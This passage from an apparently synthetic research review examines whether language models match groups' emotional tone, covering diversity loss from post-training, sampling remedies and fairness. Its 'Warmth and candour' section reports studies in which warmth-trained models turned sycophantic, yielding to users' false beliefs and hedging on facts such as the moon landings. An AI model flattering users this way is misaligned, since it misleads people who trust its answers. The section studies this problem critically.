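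Real models may not even get the average right. In the town example, such a model might write only bitter letters. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose among five options so that the first and the last would each come up half the time. In 200 separate calls, it chose the first every time, so it avoided the middle options as instructed but did not split its choices evenly.

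### What a prompt can select from

A prompt can only bring out what the model's parameters make likely, and some answers are so unlikely that ordinary settings never produce them. A model scores each possible next token. If the top two scores differ by g, the first token is e^(g/T) times as likely as the second, where T is the temperature, a setting that makes output more random when it is higher. For some of the distributions that Jang and colleagues requested, g was more than 14, which makes the top token over a million times as likely as the next at the usual temperature of 1. A 70/30 split between them would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

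Rewording the request did little. The researchers tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The average error was at least 0.43 for all of them. (The error is half the sum of the differences between two distributions, ignoring signs, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.)

The base models seem to contain the missing variety. Yu and colleagues found that the activations of all seven of their base models separated each of the five moral foundations from ordinary social norms, so models learn these distinctions before post-training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that resets some layers of a post-trained model to their pretrained values. In a test on open-ended questions, the method gave the most diverse answers in all three model families while keeping precision high. Post-training had apparently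 made some correct answers less likely, and resetting the layers made them more likely again.

The premise is weaker for prompts that contain a group's own posts, because the posts add material the model may never have produced by itself, and the model can copy their wording and mood.

### How post-training narrows a model's output

Preference training rewards a model for answers that people like, but usually penalises it for moving far from where it started. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of writing a text y is proportional to

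π(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π(y) is the probability before training, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts by writing 60 hopeful letters in 100 and 40 angry ones. If hopeful letters earn 2 points more and β is 1, their share rises to 92 in 100.

A preference for familiar text also narrows the output, even if nobody prefers hopeful letters as such. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They report finding it in preference datasets and argue that it is a major cause of lost diversity. In a simplified example where each mood is a single text, a reward of 2 × ln π(y) gives likelier texts a higher score. With β at 1, the new probability is proportional to the cube of the old one, so the split of 60 to 40 becomes 77 to 23. If angry letters had been more common, they would have gained instead. Preference training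 can therefore change the average mood, reduce the variety, or both.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the best direct comparison, following Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its training. Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every stage for both a reasoning version, Think, and an ordinary assistant, Instruct. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

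| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Both versions went through the same stages with different data. Think was trained on answers from only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much diversity at the start. Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some diversity through training on a wider range of sources. A third set of models skipped the first two stages and kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average, so post-training doesn't have to narrow the output this much.

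For creative writing, the measure fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in both final versions, although an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The final models' vocabulary stayed varied or became more so, but they used it to express much the same content. On prompts about contested values, Think lost 78 percent of its diversity. Its answers still often contradicted each other, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

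Jang and colleagues also found that models got worse at producing a requested distribution with each stage of post-training. In OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series, the average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. More training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect. Qwen2.5's base model had an error of 0.203, a version with further training on code had 0.168, and the instruction-tuned version had 0.540. The base models weren't good at this either, since all three they tested failed on both five-option distributions with unequal shares.

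Neither study measured emotions, and sixteen stories with similar plots could still differ in mood. Some of a base model's variety also comes from wrong or off-topic answers. Karouzos and colleagues could remove wrong answers only in tasks with a checkable solution, which excludes tasks like writing a tweet about masks.

### Whether post-training makes models more positive

The evidence that post-training makes models more positive is more mixed. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) compared how much distress the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models expressed. The researchers took 20 conversations in which a user repeatedly told Google's Gemma that its answer was wrong and Gemma responded with frustration. They cut off Gemma's last response, either near its start or where emotional language first appeared, and had Claude paraphrase what remained. Each of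 the six models then continued each text 50 times, and Claude scored the continuations for frustration from 0 to 10.

The three base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. When the text stopped before any emotion appeared, 6 percent of the continuations by the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 5 or more, compared with 2 percent for its base version and none for the instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

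Post-training can make a model's tone more negative as well as more positive. However, the evidence for the negative shift comes from assistants reacting to their own failures, and a model that expresses despair over a puzzle might still write cheerful tweets about masks. He and colleagues found excess optimism but tested only instruction-tuned models, so their result can't show whether post-training caused it.

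In a second experiment, Soligo and colleagues used preference training on Gemma with just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated responses in their tests fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, and the effect carried over to other kinds of questions. Training a model to prefer calm answers in one setting may also remove anger that a persona would need in another, though the researchers didn't test personas.

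### How much a label conveys

In tests by Pagan and colleagues and by Schwager and colleagues, samples of a user's own writing worked better than a written description. It is less clear whether this extends to affect. In Pagan and colleagues' study, the overuse of words for affection and optimism mostly disappeared, but only after several changes at once, so we can't attribute the improvement to the samples alone.

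More exact demographic labels don't seem to help. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew survey questions as 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average error against the public's answers was 0.46. When they matched the personas to people who had answered each question, the error was 0.48, a difference that was not statistically significant.

They also asked the same persona the same question 50 times, for 100 combinations of question and persona. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 percent of the combinations. That would be reasonable for one person with a settled opinion, but a persona with six traits stands for many people who disagree. Treating it as one person produces the error in the example of the older and younger residents.

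However, a label may give the model more information than its answers show. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution of the public's answers, the error fell to 0.22. On the 25 questions it estimated worst, the error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas. GPT-4o could therefore estimate the variety of opinion fairly well, but it didn't reproduce that variety when it answered as one persona at a time. This is evidence against the claim that the prompt conveys too little, at least for opinions, and the narrowing of the model's output better explains that gap.

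Researchers could easily run the same test on affect by asking a model what share of conservatives' tweets about mask mandates express anger, disgust or optimism, and comparing its estimates with the distributions that He and colleagues measured. If the estimates were accurate but the model's own tweets matched those distributions poorly, that would mean the label was informative enough. The model may estimate affect less accurately than opinions, because polling organisations publish survey results but few sources report how angry each party's tweets are.

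### Reacting to particular events

The prompts that He and colleagues used mention no date or event for the model to react to. Pagan and colleagues gave their models the message to answer but not the whole conversation. They suggest this is one reason the replies differed so much in meaning from the real ones.

Studies that supplied the event still found a mismatch. Wen and colleagues' models had the news articles but were often sarcastic about the wrong ones, and Marigliano and colleagues' personas expressed too little anger about a specific court ruling. Neither study tested the same persona with and without the event, so we don't know how much supplying it mattered.

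Timing seems to matter, since Ahnert and colleagues' weekly versions of Llama 3 tracked several changes in public mood. But each version learned from thousands of tweets, which record people's reactions as well as the events.

A better test would give a model headlines from the week people wrote the tweets, headlines from a random week, or no headlines. If the model can react to events as the group did, headlines from the right week should bring its output closest to the group's tweets. If headlines from a random week work equally well, the news may only be making the text more political. With tweets from many different weeks, the test could also show whether events account for some of the missing variety.

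### Why models that respond to steering can sound less human

He et al. found that instruction-tuned models responded to party labels and that base models hardly did. Yet GPT-3.5 was further from both parties than the base models were, and Pagan et al. also found base models harder to detect. These findings are compatible because a model can respond more to a prompt and still end up further from the target.

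In the example where 40 of every 100 letters from residents are angry, suppose a base model writes 20 angry letters per 100 whatever the prompt, and an instruction-tuned model writes 5 without a persona and 15 with one. Only the instruction-tuned model responds to the persona, but it still falls 25 letters short of the target, while the base model falls 20 short. Instruction tuning taught the model to act on the persona but also moved its default tone further from the residents'.

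Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it always answered A. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. Its answers switched completely when the instruction changed, but it never produced the requested mix.

Instruction tuning makes some models respond more to activation steering and others less. Yu and colleagues measured how much moral questionnaire scores changed for a given amount of steering. Instruction tuning raised this response from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B, but cut it to between a quarter and a half of its original value in the four Qwen models. The advantage of instruction-tuned models with persona prompts therefore probably comes from learning to follow instructions, and it doesn't show that they represent people's feelings better.

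Base models also have weaknesses. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that davinci-002, one of the base models in He and colleagues' study, matched the style of human texts very well but still differed significantly from them on three of six dimensions. A base model may also be hard to steer toward a particular group, even if it writes in a more human range of styles.

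### Skewed data, weak prompts and measurement errors

Other explanations may account for some or all of the gap. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Narrowing in post-training | Instruction-tuned models vary less than their own base versions, even in tests without a classifier |
| Skewed pretraining data | Base and instruction-tuned models lean toward the same group, especially on topics where that group wrote more of the training text |
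| Weak prompts | Detailed descriptions, writing samples or news close most of the gap |
| Measurement errors | The gap shrinks when people label the texts or when researchers sample from the model's full range |

He et al. attribute the models' liberal lean on COVID-19 to pretraining data, but they didn't examine that data. The lean appears in both base and instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with their explanation, although the Pythia models' training text is too old to explain it fully. A surplus of liberal tweets in the training data also can't explain why the models wrote about masks with far less anger than liberals did.

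A different skew in the training data could explain why the models are too cheerful. If most text about masks came from health agencies, the models might have learned to write like a health agency. In that case, base models should be too cheerful as well. Olmo 3 would be a good model for testing this because its training data are public. Researchers could check who wrote the text about masks and in what tone, then compare the base model's tweets with those of the Think and Instruct versions.

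Weak prompts explain some of the gap, since backstories and writing samples brought models closer to people in several studies. But a clear gap remained in most tests even with these richer prompts. GPT-4o also repeatedly failed to produce a simple 70/30 split, which is hard to blame on a vague prompt.

Classifier errors could make the affective gap look larger or smaller, but they can't explain the narrowing in survey answers, because there the model picks an option and no text needs to be classified.

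The sampling settings are another possible source of error. For the open models, He and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, so at each step the model could choose only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. If every token that could begin an angry tweet fell in the least likely 8 percent, the model would never begin one angrily. The cutoff could narrow the output of both base and instruction-tuned models. Generating a few thousand tweets without it would show how much it matters.

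Of these explanations, narrowing in post-training has the strongest support from comparisons of a model with its base version. But those comparisons don't measure a group's affect, so measurement error remains a serious alternative explanation for the gap in tweets. Skewed data seem better at explaining why a model is closer to one group than to another.

### Methods that aim at the whole distribution

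If the main problem is that a model writes the same kind of text each time, one remedy is to ask for several texts at once. In verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the model writes several answers and gives a probability for each. The version in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also tells the model to sample the answers randomly from the full distribution. Someone simulating the town could ask for ten letters, each with a probability, and then draw from them according to those probabilities.

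It's unclear how much asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers at once, on questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8 percent without probabilities and 87.2 percent with them, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4 percent without them and 93.8 percent with them. But matching a group requires the right proportions as well as the right range. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for the distribution directly.

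*Gacha Decoding* also describes a two-step method in which the model drafts a plan at a high temperature and then writes the text from it. For affect, researchers could pick a feeling at random, with a 40% chance of anger, for example, and then ask the model for a letter with that feeling. This would give the right mix of feelings if the model complied, but the researchers would need to know that mix in advance. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes a similar prompting method to make models choose among acceptable answers at stated rates.

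Simulations often need a separate answer from each persona. For these, Jang and colleagues vary the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, in 36 combinations. This lowered the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had little or no effect. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), so the added variety wasn't just noise.

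A tweet has no answer options to reorder, so only the prompt's wording can be varied. In five open-ended survey tasks, rewording the prompt made the answers of four smaller models more varied, but the researchers don't report whether the answers became more like people's. He et al. had already used a mix of ten wordings, and the emotions in the output of the two models they examined closely were still concentrated in too few categories. Rewording alone may therefore not be enough to close the gap in affect.

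Training can change the distribution more directly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the probability that two answers to the same question match. If 40 percent of letters are angry and 60 percent calm, the probability that two random letters have the same mood is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. For a model that writes 5 percent angry letters, it is 0.905. Dividing the model's probability by the first gives 1.74. A ratio above 1 means that the model varies too little, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much.

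The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on real answers from three large surveys. Before training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, the ratios for all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started out too varied, and training corrected that too. The researchers also prove that the difference between the model's and the group's probabilities of a coincidence is at most the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the group's answers. A divergence of 0.01 guarantees a difference of at most 0.1.

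This result is compatible with the large losses in Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model's variety toward that of its training texts, so answers from two other models can narrow it and answers from thousands of people can widen it. But a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the mix is right. If a model writes 60 percent angry letters and 40 percent calm ones, and the town writes the reverse, the probability that two random letters have the same tone is 0.52 for both.

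Developers could also keep more variety during preference training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this. DivPO selects training examples to preserve good but rare answers, and Spectrum Tuning trains on a range of valid answers to the same prompt.

None of the tests of these methods described here measured how closely a model matches a group's affect. The nearest evidence comes from Chu and colleagues, who achieved a closer emotional match by fine-tuning on communities' own tweets but compared only each community's total mix of emotions. To learn whether fine-tuning also restores the spread, researchers would have to compare how strongly individual tweets express each emotion and how much tweets about the same event differ.

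## Whether a closer match is desirable

He et al. measured affective alignment but declined to recommend maximising it. They argue that the right degree of alignment, and whether a model should represent every group equally, depends on the application. They expect a match to help in mental health, education and political debate, and to do harm in courts, diplomacy and news reporting. They explain these judgements but did not test them.

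### What different uses need

Simulating public discussion is the most demanding use because the model must reproduce the whole distribution of tone, including the rare furious post. Suppose a social network wants to know what would happen if it hid every post that scores above 0.8 for anger on a scale from 0 to 1. If 5 percent of real posts exceed that score but none of the model's do, the rule will appear to change nothing in the simulation. Matching the average anger of real posts wouldn't prevent this error.

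A model that moderates content needs to match how people respond to what they read, which may differ from how they write. He and colleagues expect a model aligned with liberals to flag a comment calling mask-wearing "a personal choice, not a public responsibility," and one aligned with conservatives to leave it up. Cohen quotes He warning that an AI's emotional bias could affect what it flags or suppresses. This is plausible, but a model could write like a liberal without flagging what liberals would flag.

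The useful target for moderation is the distribution of readers' judgements. Suppose 60 of 100 liberals and 20 of 100 conservatives would remove a comment. A model that gets these numbers wrong could remove one side's posts too often without anyone having chosen that policy. Even if the model gets both numbers right, the platform still has to decide whose judgement counts before it can decide whether to remove the comment.

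Emotional support has to fit the individual, but that rarely means copying their mood, since someone in despair doesn't need a despairing answer. A group's typical tone might still help a model recognise distress that its members express indirectly, and a relentlessly cheerful model could leave a user feeling ignored. But there is little evidence of a benefit. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues in which personalising a chatbot affected neither how appealing users found it nor their social and emotional health.

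Teaching also requires matching tone to an individual student, whose mood may change during a lesson. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has struggled with a problem for hours and feels stupid. The student needs a correct solution as well as encouragement, and the mood a user expresses can affect whether the model's solution is correct. When the researchers added emotional remarks to school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 11 percentage points more of them and a DeepSeek model of similar size solved 6 points fewer. He and colleagues expect emotional adaptation to improve students' engagement and comprehension, but neither study tested students.

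### Angry posts and the people behind them

A model that accurately reproduces online anger also reproduces the abuse in it. If it exactly matched the X users in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, it would write about 5 toxic replies in every 100. These replies would hurt nobody in a closed simulation, and removing them would make the simulation less accurate, but on a live platform they would reach real people. The objection to matching users this closely is therefore stronger when the text is published than when it is produced for research. Developers could filter out the abuse and keep the anger, though the result would be less realistic.

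The objection that people who post don't represent their whole group is harder to answer. Suppose a tenth of a party's supporters write 80 percent of the supporters' tweets about masks, and half of those tweets are angry, while only 10 percent of the other supporters' tweets are. Overall, 42 percent of the tweets are angry, but if we count each supporter equally, the average is 14 percent. A model that writes 15 percent angry tweets would seem far too calm compared with the tweets, even though it nearly matches the average supporter. Making it match the tweets would make it misrepresent most of the party.

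Whether a closer match to tweets is desirable depends on the goal. A simulation of Twitter should match active posters. To learn how a party's voters feel, researchers could count each user once instead of each tweet, but they would still miss everyone who never posts. Surveys, or writing requested from a representative sample, could fill that gap.

### Warmth and candour

A model that adapts its tone to please users may also correct them less often. The best-known evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers in 1,617 real conversations, making the tone warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge,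 common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| Added to the question | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points. That range presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question, since the averages for the four tests were between 4.9 and 8.6 points. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), an original model said that the Apollo moon landings were authentic and that the evidence was overwhelming, while the warm version answered the same question by saying that there were many differing opinions.

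Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever tone it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the three largest models on the same conversations in a terse, neutral style. The retrained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests warmth caused the damage, although the terse style may have encouraged accurate answers.

Shi and colleagues argue that the proper control is a model trained on the original conversations. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones on the three tests that both studies used, which cover general knowledge, medical knowledge and common falsehoods. These averages are calculated from their published scores. They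 conclude that most of the drop came from training on conversations that differ greatly from the test questions.

Both studies could be right. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, only the smallest model lost accuracy on a general knowledge exam, so small models may lose accuracy from any fine-tuning, which could hide a separate effect of warmth. For two of the three shared tests, Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which give a warm model less room to hedge or agree with the user than open-ended questions do. They also measured sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when the users are wrong, on a separate set of questions instead of adding false beliefs to the factual ones.

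Another of their experiments gives some support to the concern about warmth. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. In one version every answer was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the task: direct for maths, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table shows scores on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it otherwise states.

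| Model | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and the suited tone did better than uniform warmth in each. GPT-4o wrote the two sets of answers separately, so they may differ in more than tone. Sycophancy remained common with the suited tone. Llama resisted the user's view in only 9.6 percent of cases, up from 3.7 percent.

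Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions the researchers gave GPT-4o for rewriting answers. They asked it to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to validate the user's feelings. A model trained on such answers could easily learn to validate the user's beliefs too.

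Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score sympathy and candour separately. In their example, a user who believes the earth is flat has just been ridiculed for saying so. A good reply expresses sympathy for the humiliation and states clearly that the earth is round. They tested eight widely used models in conversations where another model played users who kept pressing their point over five messages. The models tended to give way or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold. Sympathy and candour are compatible in principle, but telling a model to be accurate doesn't reliably produce both.

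Users may not notice the loss of accuracy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. If a fitting tone builds trust, as He argues, that is a reason for caution as well as a benefit, because trust helps users only if the model is reliable.

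This evidence applies only indirectly to matching a group, because the warm models used a friendly tone with everybody, whereas a model that matched an angry group would often be hostile. Such a model might contradict users more readily, or it might repeat the group's mistakes in an angrier voice. He and colleagues warn that an overly empathetic model in a court could present the facts in a biased way, and the findings do make this more plausible.

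### Persuasion in a group's own moral language

People can be easier to persuade when an argument appeals to values they already hold. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Voelkel and Willer, in which progressive economic policies won more support from conservatives and moderates when the message appealed to patriotism, family or tradition. The 2026 study also found that persuasion in online discussions correlates with similarity in the values people express. This doesn't show that similar values cause persuasion, since people who share values may have been closer to agreement from the start.

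He and colleagues see a benefit for election campaigns, which could address different groups of voters more effectively. But a campaign could also use this ability to give each group a different moral reason for the same policy without believing any of them. Appealing to an audience's values isn't dishonest in itself. A reasonable test of honesty is whether the campaign would let every group see all the messages.

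It is uncertain how much tailoring adds to a message's persuasive power. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three experiments in which people rated their agreement on a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message from a model or talking to one. Researchers randomised whether the model used the participant's personal data. According to *Tailored to you*, personalisation had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its post-training and its rhetorical strategy. The personal data consisted of demographics and initial attitudes, so the experiments provide little evidence about moral language in particular.

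*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises recent studies of conversations about giving to charity. In these studies, changing a model's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donations.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A poor imitation of a group's moral tone could therefore backfire. That would hinder both a manipulative campaign and a health agency trying to explain a vaccine to people who distrust it.

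Preventing models from matching a group's affect would probably make them only slightly less persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour as well as attitudes. But small additional effects can still matter at scale. If tailoring changed the votes of an extra 0.5 percent of a million people, that would be 5,000 votes.

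### Equal distance from two groups

Many people would call a model fair if it represented all groups equally well. By that standard, the models in He and colleagues' study did better on abortion than on COVID-19, where they leaned toward liberals. But nearly all of them fell below the partisan baseline on abortion too, so they represented liberals and conservatives about equally badly.

Suppose liberals' tweets on some topic are 50 percent angry, 30 percent sad and 20 percent optimistic, and conservatives' are 30 percent angry, 50 percent sad and 20 percent optimistic. The two groups' alignment with each other is 0.81, calculated without the weighting for related emotions.

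| Model | Anger | Sadness | Optimism | Alignment with liberals | Alignment with conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Leaning liberal | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The cheerful model matches liberals and conservatives equally well, but the liberal-leaning model matches both groups much better. If equality were the only goal, making the liberal-leaning model cheerful would count as an improvement, even though it would help neither group. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A better rule would first require a minimum match with each group and only then compare the groups. The lower of a model's two scores is also more informative than the difference between them, since it is 0.86 for the liberal-leaning model and 0.37 for the cheerful one.

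The midpoint model does best by this rule, but it still doesn't write like either side. If a model is meant to speak as one group at a time, it should match each group closely when a user asks for that group, and equality then means responding equally well to steering toward each. It isn't obvious that a chatbot's default tone should resemble either side's. A calm answer about masks may serve both sides better than one that averages their anger.

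Equal treatment can also conflict with accurate representation when groups differ in size. He and colleagues argue that representation should be "contextually calibrated, not merely equalized." They suggest that a model on a global platform should reflect its worldwide users without over-representing any one group, while a model for a local mental health service should fit its own community. But if 90 percent of a platform's users belong to one group, an accurate model will mostly sound like that group. Giving half the model's output to a second group with 10 percent of the users would treat the groups equally but misrepresent the platform. Someone simulating the platform needs the accurate mix, while someone who wants to show readers how each side talks may prefer the equal split.
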